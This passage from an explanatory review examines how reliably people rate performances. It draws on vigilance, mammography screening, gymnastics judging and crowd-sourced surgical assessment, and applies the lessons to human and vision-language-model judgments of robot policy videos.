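| Hidden contact | Not at all, unless it has a visible effect | Inferred |

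## Fatigue, viewing order and social influence

Viewers can miss a clearly visible fault after watching for hours or after seeing hundreds of attempts without one. Their ratings can also depend on the previous performance and on what other people think of the performer. Averaging across raters reduces these errors only if the errors differ from one rater to the next.

### Detection over a long watch

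During World War II, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review concerned mainly with tank crews, reports that accuracy on this task fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In later studies with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

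Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth could reduce or even remove the decrement with a half-hour break, a telephone call during the task, or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay more attention had no effect.

People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling them from everything else, or because they have become less willing to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It measures sensitivity as

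d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals wrongly reported)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a rater checks robot attempts for faults:

| | Faults reported | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| An hour later, if only more cautious | 65% | 4% | 2.1 |
| An hour later, if less able to see faults | 65% | 10% | 1.7 |

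A rater who becomes more cautious will score later videos more generously, but should apply much the same threshold to two videos watched back to back. Losing sensitivity, however, makes a rater's comparisons less reliable as well as their scores.

Researchers still disagree about how much sensitivity people lose. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in most of them, and the average effect size was 0.71, measured against the background variation in each study. Critics reply that people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further, so when people become more cautious, only their detections drop, which looks like lost sensitivity.

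Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, they added the names of other creatures, which are easier to mistake for targets. When the team compared responses to only the targets and these lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate think lost sensitivity should not be ruled out for every task, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the cause of the decline a central open question.

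### Rare events

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1% of the images.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar difference among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study, and missed only 12%. Because they missed fewer cancers even in such a long session,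 fatigue probably doesn't explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. They attribute the higher miss rate in the clinic mainly to caution about reporting cancer, since false alarms were also somewhat less common there (20% against 27%, not a significant difference). But the error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and caution alone would not lower d′. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, though with 50 cancers the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

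The effect also occurs with video. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) analyzed experiments in which drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each contained a hazard. In the main experiment, hazards appeared in either 50% or 4% of clips. The miss rate was higher in the 4% condition, by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter.

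The drivers in that experiment learned after each clip whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect was less than half as large. Robot annotators often get no feedback, so they may be less prone to the effect, but videos of a robot hitting something could still be rare enough for it to matter.

Mind wandering may partly explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for common or rare targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Extra raters should help if their attention lapses at different moments, but less so if they have all grown cautious, because they will then tend to miss the same doubtful cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two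 people search together did not solve the problem in Wolfe's experiments.

The way a team combines its raters' reports also affects how many faults it misses. Suppose each of three raters independently misses 30% of collisions. A majority vote misses 22%, while accepting any single report misses only 3% but raises more false alarms. For faults that most raters miss, a majority vote is worse than a single rater. If each rater notices 40% of faults, as the international judges did in the rhythmic gymnastics experiment, a majority of three will report only 35%.

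Hiding policy names does nothing about rare-event misses, and neither does shuffling the videos, because the event remains just as rare.

### Do trained professionals tire?

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer read mammograms in batches and find cancer in fewer than 1% of women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether fatigue makes them miss cancers. The randomized trial covered almost 1.2 million women at 46 English screening centers, where two of 360 trained readers examined each woman's mammograms.

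For half of the batches, both readers viewed the women's images in the same order, and for the rest, one reader viewed them in reverse. If readers miss more cancers as they tire, reversing the order should help, because the images one reader sees last are the ones the other sees first.

Having the readers view cases in opposite orders made no significant difference to cancer detection. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Based on earlier records, the team had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points. That is above the interval, so a benefit that large is unlikely. In a further analysis, the first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth woman as for the first.

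A typical batch had only 35 women and took less than half an hour, perhaps too short for fatigue to show. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the trial's records to follow readers who worked through several batches without a 20-minute break. It also counted cancers found within three years of screening.

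| Women read since the last break | Share recalled for more tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not fall significantly. The researchers conclude that screening programs should let experts work without a break for as long as they choose, up to about 200 women's cases in one session.

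The evidence that readers don't miss more cancers is weaker than this suggests. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a factor of about 0.92 (0.79 to 1.03), so a modest decline in detection is quite possible.

In Norway, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) did find a decline in detections, using 2.9 million readings. According to the English team, detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The English estimate implies a fall in detections of about 4% over the same number of cases, so the two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both countries, any loss was much smaller than the laboratory studies would predict.

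This is reassuring for people who rate still images, but less so for people who rate video. A tumor stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, while the double jump of Mackworth's clock hand lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between screening and traditional vigilance experiments. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect longer signals more reliably, up to about four seconds. Many robot faults, such as a brief slip, are much shorter than that.

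Control over the pace may also matter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined clearly over time only when images arrived quickly. An annotator who can pause and replay a robot video is more like a radiologist, while one who sees each video once at a fixed pace is more like Mackworth's volunteers.

Gymnastics judges cannot replay routines or control the pace, and they work long days. In the Olympics.com interview, Mercier describes the rhythmic gymnastics world championships in Valencia, where organizers turned off the air conditioning so that drafts would not move the ribbons. The arena reached about 35°C, and judges had to sit there for 10 to 12 hours. Mercier expected that some judges tire during such days, but said in 2023 that the available data were not yet rich enough to measure this fatigue.

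Comparing judges with the panel's median would not reveal fatigue that affected them all equally, even with better data. A robotics team can show each judge the videos in a different random order. Judges will then be tired during different videos, so averaging their judgments can reduce the error from fatigue.

### Viewing order

The mammogram records also contain a well-measured order effect. A reader was about 44% more likely to recall a woman at the start of a session than one 200 places later. Recalls also fell when readers went through the same batch in reverse, so differences between the women don't explain the pattern.

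Gymnasts who perform later tend to receive higher marks. Mercier and Heiniger cite experiments by Plessner in which a competitor received better marks when performing last than first. Teams often save their best gymnasts for last, so judges may expect more of later performers and see what they expect. Mercier and Heiniger also cite an analysis of the 2004 Olympics by Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner, in which gymnasts received more generous marks than expected if the gymnast before them had done well.

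The experiments are better evidence of cause than the Olympic records, because strong gymnasts may often follow other strong gymnasts in a real competition. Any analysis of the records has to separate this pattern from the judges' error.

A small bias toward the previous mark could decide a close contest. Suppose judges move each mark a tenth of the way toward the preceding one. If two gymnasts both deserve 8.5, but one follows a routine marked 9.0 and the other a routine marked 8.0, they will receive 8.55 and 8.45. Adding judges who watch in the same order won't close that gap. If each judge watched the recordings in a different random order, the bias would vary from judge to judge, and averaging their marks would shrink the gap.

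Order can also matter within a pair of videos. The Bradley-Terry model can include it as a bonus, h, for the video that comes first:

P(A preferred to B, with A first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + h)))

If two policies are equally good and h is 0.2, raters will prefer the one shown first 55% of the time. Even a thousand raters would share this bias if the same policy always came first. If each policy comes first in half of the comparisons, raters will prefer each one 50% of the time. Balancing the order also works well for unequal policies. If a − b is 1, raters should prefer A 73.1% of the time without an order effect, and 72.9% with h at 0.2 and a balanced order.

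### Conformity and reputation

Judges who see one another's marks tend to shift their own toward them. Mercier and Heiniger cite work by Boen and colleagues, who found that open feedback led gymnastics judges to adapt their marks to the rest of the panel's. Conforming in this way makes a panel look more reliable without making its marks more accurate.

Suppose five judges typically err by 0.3 points each, independently. The error in their average is then typically 0.13 points. If the other four see the first judge's mark and move theirs halfway toward it, all the gaps between the marks shrink by half, so the panel appears to agree much better. But the first judge's error now has far more influence on the average, and the typical error in the average rises to 0.19 points, about the same as for two and a half independent judges.

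Raters have to give their verdicts before they see anyone else's, because averaging, hiding the performer's name and shuffling the viewing order cannot restore independence once it is lost. Even professionals don't always do this. At 30 of the 46 centers in the English mammogram trial, the computer system did not hide the first reader's decision from the second.

A performer's reputation can influence raters who never communicate. According to Mercier and Heiniger, Findlay and Ste-Marie found that figure skating judges overrate skaters with a good reputation. If every judge knows the skater, they share the error, and neither a larger panel nor a random viewing order will remove it. Hiding the performer's identity will, but that is hardly possible for a famous skater on the ice.

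Hiding a person's identity from raters is easier with recordings of surgery. Kramp, van Det and colleagues (2015), in *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment*, muted videos of three trainees removing gallbladders and added subtitles, so that raters would not recognize anyone's voice. But the subtitles included the supervisor's instructions, and labels marked the parts where the supervisor took over, so raters could easily tell which trainee needed the most help, even without knowing who the trainees were.

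Robotics teams can hide the name of a policy, though raters may still recognize a lab's robot or a policy's habits.

Mercier and Heiniger consider the unconscious biases of gymnastics judges reasonably small, and regard judging skill as much more important.

### One impression for every item

A rater who likes one aspect of a performance may score everything else more generously, which psychologists call the halo effect. A bad impression can also lower the other scores. For example, if a robot drops a cup at the end of an otherwise smooth attempt, a rater might also mark down its smoothness.

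Real differences in skill are hard to distinguish from a halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression and repeat it on every item. In Kramp and colleagues' study, the novice had the lowest median score on all seven OSATS items, and the most experienced trainee had the highest or tied for highest. Surgeons may well improve at everything together, but a halo effect would produce similar scores. To tell the two apart, researchers would need performances that they know to be good in one respect and bad in another.

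A halo can also make a form look more reliable. If scores on seven items correlate at 0.6, Cronbach's alpha for the form is 0.91, whether the correlation comes from skill or from a halo. Averaging the items doesn't remove the shared impression. Averaging over raters helps if each of them forms a different impression, but not if they all react to the same event, such as a dropped cup. Blinding removes a halo caused by a famous name, but not one caused by the performance itself. Showing the recordings in random order doesn't remove either kind.

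The same problem could affect robot studies that ask about several qualities separately, such as the one by Torne and colleagues. If annotators choose their overall favorite for every quality, the separate answers will add little information.

### Careless rating

Some raters give identical scores on every item because they aren't paying attention. Kramp and colleagues asked surgeons and senior trainees to spend about two and a half hours rating each of the three videos on three forms. They excluded one surgeon who gave identical scores on all items in four of the nine forms. The raters they kept did this on up to two forms.

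Identical scores don't prove carelessness, since a novice may deserve the lowest score on every item. The team suspected that unmotivated raters had made an earlier study less reliable, so this time it gave a box of wine worth about $85 to every rater who finished.

In a pairwise comparison, a careless annotator might always choose the video on the left. Suppose 10% of the answers come from such people and two policies are equally good. If one policy is always on the left, it will win 55% of the comparisons, and collecting more answers from the same mix of people won't change that. Randomizing the sides removes this advantage, but the careless answers will then favor each policy half the time, which would reduce a true preference of 80% to 77%. Neither blinding the annotators nor collecting more answers of the same kind would correct this.

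## Experts compared with novices and crowds

Surgeons have little time to rate videos, so several research teams have tried using crowds instead, meaning dozens of untrained people who each rate a video online, usually for a small fee. If the crowd's average rating matches the experts' ratings, a team could replace a few expensive experts with many cheaper raters.

### Crowds on simple tasks

Crowds judge basic surgical drills well. In *Crowd sourced assessment of technical skills for validation*, crowd workers gave 1,840 ratings of keyhole surgery exercises in about 48 hours, 60 times faster than a panel of surgeons. The crowd scored a randomly chosen performance that the panel passed above a randomly chosen one that it failed about 97% of the time. Measurements of instrument movement matched the panel about equally well, so raters may need to understand little more than movement to judge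 these drills.

*Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a review of 32 studies, reports mostly strong correlations between crowd and expert ratings, typically 0.7 to 0.95. In six of the studies, the correlation was questionable or not significant.

Crowds have also matched experts on parts of real operations. In *Crowdsourcing assessment of surgeon dissection of renal artery*, the crowd's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.82, although the ICC among the experts was only 0.38. If that ICC describes a single expert, the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.65, and even a perfect measure of skill should correlate with that average at only about 0.80 (the square root of 0.65). Either the crowd judged skill extremely well, or it made some of the same errors as the experts. For example, both groups might have overrated fast surgeons.

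Patient outcomes offer a more independent check. *Technical skill assessment of surgeons performing robot assisted radical prostatectomy* (Ghani, 2017) reported crowd ratings of 29 surgeons who remove prostates with a surgical robot. Patients of the top-rated quarter had fewer readmissions and catheter replacements than patients of the bottom quarter, but excess bleeding was no less common among them. Each quarter contained only about seven surgeons.

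### Laypeople and surgeons on a harder operation

*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) found much worse results. The study used 45 videos of 15 surgeons, each performing three parts of a prostate removal on a simulator. Five had never performed robotic surgery, five were experienced in other robotic operations, and five specialized in this one.

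The lay raters were 149 volunteers (median age 65) from a Danish panel of patients. They read an explanation of the operation and the rating form (a version of GEARS), then each rated the first five minutes of ten videos. Two surgeons who had each performed at least 110 of these operations rated all 45 videos, after practicing together on other videos until they agreed on the standard.

Agreement was 0.61 between the two surgeons and 0.29 among the laypeople. The surgeons' figure is probably the reliability of their average score, in which case one surgeon's reliability was only about 0.44. One surgeon also tended to score several points lower than the other. The experts were therefore an unreliable standard, but the lay ratings had little relation to theirs. A layperson's score differed from the surgeons' average by about 5.8 points on a scale from 5 to 25. Some of that gap could come from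 a difference in strictness, which would not affect how the performances ranked.

After each video, the laypeople also said whether they would trust this surgeon to operate on them:

| Surgeon in the video | Laypeople who said yes |
|---|---|
| Novice | 49% |
| Experienced in other robotic operations | 52% |
| Experienced in this operation | 52% |

If we used these answers to choose between a novice and a specialist, and tossed a coin when the answers were the same, we would choose the specialist about 51.5% of the time.

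The comparison of GEARS scores was less fair to the laypeople. The team tested the surgeons' ratings on each performer's total for all three parts of the operation, but tested the lay ratings on each part separately, with only five performers per group. On average, the laypeople scored specialists higher than novices in all three parts, though the difference was significant in only one. They may have seen a little of the difference in skill. The surgeons could tell novices from specialists but not from the middle group.

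Having some medical knowledge did not seem to help. Laypeople with a healthcare education were slightly further from the surgeons' scores than other laypeople. In *Medical Students Cannot Assess Robotic Surgeons Performing Radical Prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2024) had 50 medical students rate the same performances, and the students could not tell the skill levels apart either, even with full-length videos. However, each video received two to nine ratings, so the students' averages were less precise than a crowd's.

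Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, found a similar gap on real operations to remove part of the esophagus. They cut videos of eight operations into 64 clips, one per phase, and had at least 30 crowd workers and two experts rate each clip for general technique. The experts also rated the full operations on a detailed form made for this procedure. The experts' technique scores for individual phases had a correlation of 0.45 with the detailed scores, and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.02.

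The experts had an advantage in that comparison because the same two people gave both sets of scores for an operation, so an early impression of a surgeon could have influenced both. Blood loss is a better test. Operations that the experts scored higher tended to have less bleeding (correlation −0.81), while the crowd's correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could easily be due to chance. But there were only eight operations, and the experts may have seen the bleeding in the clips.

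Olsen and colleagues suggest that earlier crowds did better because they rated simple drills by people whose skill varied widely. The wider range of skill probably helped, but it can't fully explain the result, because the surgeons in both prostate studies could tell novices from specialists using the same videos.

### Do crowds just follow speed?

People often worry that crowds reward fast, smooth movement without knowing what the operation requires. Two experiments tested the effect of speed by changing how fast the videos played. *The effect of video playback speed on surgeon technical skill perception* (Kelly, Petersen and colleagues, 2020) used ten videos of the peg transfer drill. Doubling the normal speed raised the crowd's scores for experts by about 1.8 points and for novices by about 0.6, on a scale from 4 to 20. The researchers think the novices gained less because their mistakes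 were still obvious.

In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with the first minute of 56 real robotic operations. Doubling the playback speed raised scores by about 0.2 points for the better surgeons and 0.3 for the weaker ones. These changes are small on a scale from 5 to 25, but less so given that most surgeons in the collection scored between 20 and 22. At the fastest speed, 3.6 times normal, the two groups looked almost equally skilled.

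In both experiments, speeding up the videos raised scores for other qualities, such as gentleness and depth perception, about as much on average as it raised scores for efficiency. This supports the worry that raters mistake speed for skill, since playback speed doesn't change how gently a surgeon worked. But neither experiment included surgeons as raters, so we don't know whether experts would have made the same mistake. Speed is also a useful clue in an unaltered video, because skilled surgeons usually finish sooner.

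A short clip of a real operation may also show little about the surgeon's skill. The team had labeled surgeons "expert" or "proficient" based on crowd ratings of about 15 minutes of video. When crowds rated only the first minute at normal speed, 22 of the 56 surgeons moved to the other half of the ranking. About 28 would have moved if the two sets of ratings had been unrelated.

*Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety* (Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2017) tested whether crowd workers could learn to judge a safety step in gallbladder removal. Before cutting anything, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. This "critical view of safety" helps prevent injury to the bile duct. The workers watched a tutorial on it and then scored clips of up to a minute. On 40 clips that five experts also scored, the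 crowd's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.89.

Both groups put 16 of the clips in the top class for technique, but the surgeon had achieved a satisfactory view in only two of them (12.5%). The crowd's average score for the view in those 16 clips was 3.8, close to the experts' 3.6 and well below the 5 needed. So the crowd workers could recognize skillful technique and still see that the surgeon had left out a safety step. However, technique and safety scores were correlated across all 40 clips, which probably accounts for some of the 0.89.

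Crowds seem to have more trouble judging an operation as a whole. In *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance*, Deal, Scully and colleagues (2020) compared crowd workers' and supervising surgeons' ratings of 32 operations performed by residents. Scores on a form for keyhole technique correlated with the same group's ratings of overall performance at 0.93 for the supervisors and −0.06 for the crowd. The supervisors had been in the operating room and knew the residents, so a general opinion of each resident may explain part of their consistency.

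### Residents and surgeons

Residents know what an operation requires but have less experience than surgeons. In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, one of 31 residents and one of 19 surgeons scored each of the 283 gallbladder removals. They agreed less on some criteria than the overall ICC of 0.632 suggests:

| What the raters had to judge | ICC, average of two raters | ICC, one rater |
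|---|---|---|
| Whether the surgeon had cleared the triangle between the ducts and the liver | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Whether the lower part of the gallbladder's bed on the liver was visible | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Whether two separate structures visibly connected to the gallbladder | 0.72 | 0.56 |

To give full marks for the triangle, a rater had to be certain that no other structure remained in it. That is probably harder than confirming that two structures are visible.

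A total of 5 or 6 points counted as a satisfactory view. Residents and surgeons gave the same verdict on 71% of the videos (kappa 0.42). When they disagreed, the resident was usually stricter (52 videos, compared with 30 where the surgeon was stricter). But surgeons failed 23% of the 128 videos that residents passed, and relying on the resident could be dangerous in those cases.

The researchers conclude that residents are as capable as surgeons at this task, but their data aren't enough to show this because no two surgeons scored the same video. Surgeons' extra experience made little difference to agreement if two surgeons would also have reached a kappa of about 0.42, but a large difference if they would have reached 0.80.

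### Does it help to have done it yourself?

Experts may know what counts as an error, notice more because they have watched many performances, and have experience making the movement themselves. Surgeons usually have all three advantages, but researchers can partly separate them in sports.

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed videos of free throws to ten professional players, ten coaches and sports journalists, and ten novices. The videos stopped at various points, some before the ball had left the shooter's hand. Viewers had to predict whether the ball would go in or say they didn't know.

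| Group | Correct | Wrong | Correct when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists had watched about as much basketball as the players, yet they were hardly better than the novices at predicting shots. They made more predictions than the novices, but a larger share were wrong. The players could often predict the result from the shooter's body alone.

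This is good evidence that playing helps people predict shots, though players may also differ from coaches in other ways. Blindfolded practice is a cleaner test, because people experience the movement without seeing it. *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, by Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, describes an experiment by Casile and Giese in which people learned an unfamiliar arm movement while blindfolded and were then better at recognizing it by sight.

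The evidence is more mixed for judging quality. Among 58 judges who rated gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam, those who could perform it themselves judged it better. But *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018) tested 35 judges on videos of 21 vaults and found that being able to do the vault made no difference to how well they judged. Judges with a higher license did better, and they looked more often at the gymnast, especially at the head and arms.

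Heinen and colleagues compared 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring vault with 23 sports students who could do one but had no training as judges. The two groups ranked 20 vaults very similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, although the students gave scores about one point lower on a scale from 0 to 8. The two groups seem to have used different cues. Nine measurements based on the judging rules, such as takeoff speed and body angle, explained 68% of the variation in the judges' scores but only 41% in the students'. The students' scores were related to how closely the whole movement resembled a model vault.

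The researchers conclude that either kind of experience can help people judge gymnastics, but they did not test anyone who had neither. All the raters saw three sample vaults with typical scores before they began. Complete novices might have ranked the vaults almost as well after the same introduction.

### What might carry over to robots

Applying these studies to robots that choose their own actions requires inference. Knowledge of errors probably carries over best, because people can learn it from instructions. Most people already know what it means to set a cup upright on a plate, so their judgments of that task may resemble crowds' judgments of surgical drills more than laypeople's judgments of prostate surgery. They may not know when a motor is straining or an arm has almost reached the limit of its movement. An engineer could explain the visible signs of these problems in a tutorial,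 as Deal and colleagues did for gallbladder surgery.

Skill at judging recordings may transfer only partly to new setups. Someone who has watched hundreds of attempts by one robot might spot its usual errors immediately, but have to relearn what errors look like with a different gripper or camera angle. Watching alone may not be enough to build this skill, as the results for coaches and journalists judging free throws suggest. Raters might learn more if they could check their judgments against the robot's force readings or the object's final position.

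Bodily experience is the least likely to help in judging a robot with a two-fingered gripper and a camera on one wrist, because the human body is so different. People who have operated the same robot by remote control have the closest equivalent. They know how it feels to position the gripper with a poor view of the object, though a policy may fail in ways that a human operator never would.

Raters' experience of having a human body could even mislead them about robots. A person who pauses is often unsure, but a robot may pause while it calculates its next movement, or change direction because a sensor has detected something the video doesn't show. And while a person usually needs practice to move both fast and well, an engineer can sometimes make a robot faster just by changing a setting. If people judge robots as crowds judged the sped-up operations, they will rate the faster robot as gentler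 too.

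## How far people agree when they compare robot recordings

Studies of surgeons and athletes can only suggest how people will judge robots, but five studies from 2025 and 2026 collected judgments of robots directly. In three of them (Wang and colleagues, Atreya and colleagues, and *RobotArena ∞*), people said which of two attempts was better. In the other two, annotators assessed one attempt at a time. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models can steer a simulated robot arm, and *RoboGaze* (2026) tested how well AI models can find faults in robot videos that other AI models had generated.

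| Study | Who judged | What they watched | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three annotators | Two sets of 200 pairs of simulated videos | Which attempt was better, with no ties |
| Atreya and colleagues | Evaluators at seven universities | 612 pairs of live attempts by a real robot | How far each attempt got, and which policy they preferred |
| *RobotArena ∞* | Paid online workers | Pairs of simulated videos, for 8,749 comparisons | Which attempt was better, or a tie |
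| Zhang and colleagues | Three annotators | Full records of 3,360 simulated attempts | Nine yes-or-no questions about each attempt |
| *RoboGaze* | Annotators with robotics training | 914 AI-generated clips | What went wrong, when and how badly |

None of the five studies measured how well people agree about recordings of a real robot. Only the evaluators in Atreya and colleagues' study watched a real robot, and they watched it in person.

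### What 80% unanimity means

Wang and colleagues' three annotators all chose the same video in 80.0% of pairs from the simulator the team had matched to its own robot, and in 78.5% of pairs from LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tasks.

If the annotators had tossed coins, they would have been unanimous 25% of the time. To see what 80% implies, imagine asking a very large number of similar people about each pair, and call the more popular answer the consensus. Suppose each annotator sides with the consensus with probability p. If p is the same for every annotator and every pair, and the annotators depart from the consensus independently, then

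share of unanimous pairs = p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p)

At 80% unanimity, each annotator sides with the consensus about 93% of the time. With only 200 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 95%. A majority vote of three such annotators would match the consensus in 98.5% of pairs.

On average, any two of the three annotators agreed on 87% of the pairs of recordings, counting split votes, where two of them still agree. That gives a kappa of 0.73, a little below the 0.78 that Groenier and colleagues found when they pooled studies of surgical rating forms.

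The weakest assumption in this calculation is that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose 73% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and the annotators guessed on the remaining 27%. They would again be unanimous 80% of the time, but the majority vote on more than 50 of the 200 pairs would be random. The truth is probably between these two cases. We can't tell where from the unanimity figure alone, but asking the same annotators about the same pairs again a week later would help.

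Agreement also depends on the mix of pairs. In each set, 67 pairs had one success and one failure, 67 had two failures and 66 had two successes. If the annotators were unanimous on every success-failure pair, they must have been unanimous on 93 of the other 133 pairs, or 70%. On those pairs, each annotator would side with the consensus about 89% of the time, and kappa would be 0.60. If they sometimes split over a success and a failure, they were unanimous on more than 70% of the same-outcome pairs, so 70% is a lower limit, though probably close to the real figure.

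Even when two attempts have the same outcome, one can be clearly better. Some of the six policies almost never succeeded, and some failed attempts consisted of small back-and-forth movements that made no progress. In one example, one robot reaches into a box and tries to move a block before failing, while the other only twitches. Most people could easily choose between those two failures, so the annotators may have agreed less often on pairs that were closer in quality.

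### AI models as extra annotators

Wang and colleagues collected the human votes mainly to test vision-language models, AI models that take images or video with text and answer in text. Eight such models described each video and then used the descriptions to choose the better attempt. The annotators' instructions closely followed the models' prompt, including a warning not to hallucinate.

On videos from the matched simulator, the models agreed with the annotators' majority vote on 88.5% to 93.0% of pairs. The paper gives the average as 91.9%, but its eight figures average 90.9%. On LIBERO, they agreed on 78.0% to 87.0% of pairs, with an average of 82.9%.

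In the matched simulator, a fourth person would have agreed with the majority 92% of the time if all pairs were equally hard, and 87% of the time if some pairs were obvious and the rest were pure guesses. The models therefore did about as well as another annotator. On LIBERO, a fourth person would have agreed with the majority 86% to 91% of the time, and most of the models did worse. All eight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

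The models also seem to have slightly different biases, which their agreement with people doesn't reveal. Two of the policies, X-VLA and π0.5, succeeded about equally often on the real robot (65.7% and 63.6%), but five of the models ranked π0.5 higher and three ranked X-VLA higher. According to the fitted strengths, the smallest Qwen model would choose π0.5 in 57% of comparisons, and the largest would choose X-VLA in 55%. Each model compared the two policies 2,000 times, so chance would typically move these percentages by only about one point.

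When the team swapped the order of the two descriptions, the models chose the same video 91.5% of the time. For nearly tied pairs, they tended to favor the video described first. The annotators saw the videos in random order, but the team did not ask them to judge each pair again in the opposite order, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

People have a clearer advantage when the task is to list faults. *RoboGaze* includes 210 clips in which the annotators found no failure. The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to reason step by step, reported at least one failure in 81% of them. Senior annotators largely agreed with one another about which clips were clean, with a score of 93%. The RoboGaze system, which has a second AI step check each reported failure, reduced Gemini's false alarm rate to 9%. An AI model may therefore be a decent substitute for a person when picking the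 better of two videos, but a poor one when looking for faults, unless its reports are checked.

### Judging beside a real robot

In Atreya and colleagues' blinded comparisons, the evaluators chose their own tasks and arranged the objects. They gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred and explained why. They stood beside the robot, so they could move to get a better view, hear a motor strain and inspect an object afterwards, none of which a person watching a recording can do.

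In 11% of comparisons, or about 67 of the 612, the preference did not match the progress scores. Either the evaluator gave equal scores but still preferred one policy, or preferred the policy with the lower score. The written explanations show what the scores missed:

- Both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again.
- Both put down a cup, but one then kept grabbing at it.
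- Both nearly finished a task, but one moved decisively while the other, in the evaluator's view, got there by luck after several tries.
- Both took an object out of a bowl, but only one put it on the table beside the bowl, which the evaluator considered more natural.

The last example concerns what the instruction meant rather than how well the robot moved, and two careful evaluators could easily disagree about it. None of the seven explanations in the paper mentions force or sound, so a viewer could probably have reached the same verdicts from a good recording. But seven examples that the authors chose to illustrate a point can't show how often being present changed the verdict.

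The study can't show how well evaluators agree, because only one person judged each pair of attempts. But it tests whether their preferences produce a good ranking of policies. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts. The team averaged the progress scores from all these attempts to produce a reference ranking. Rankings based on the pairwise preferences matched it well after about 100 comparisons.

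The evaluators' preferences also matched the reference ranking better than a conventional evaluation did, in which each policy made 44 attempts at a fixed set of 17 tasks. But the preferences had an advantage, since they came from the same people and the same tasks as the reference ranking. Two of every seven attempts used for the reference ranking were ones the evaluators had compared. If evaluators all overrated fast policies, both rankings would contain the same mistake. The result is good evidence that a modest number of preferences can replace a much larger set of human scores, but it doesn't show that those scores were right.

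Atreya and colleagues saved the robot's camera images and actions from every attempt. Researchers could therefore have other people judge the same attempts from video and compare their verdicts with those of the evaluators who were in the room. This would directly measure how much viewers lose by seeing only a recording.

### Paid viewers online

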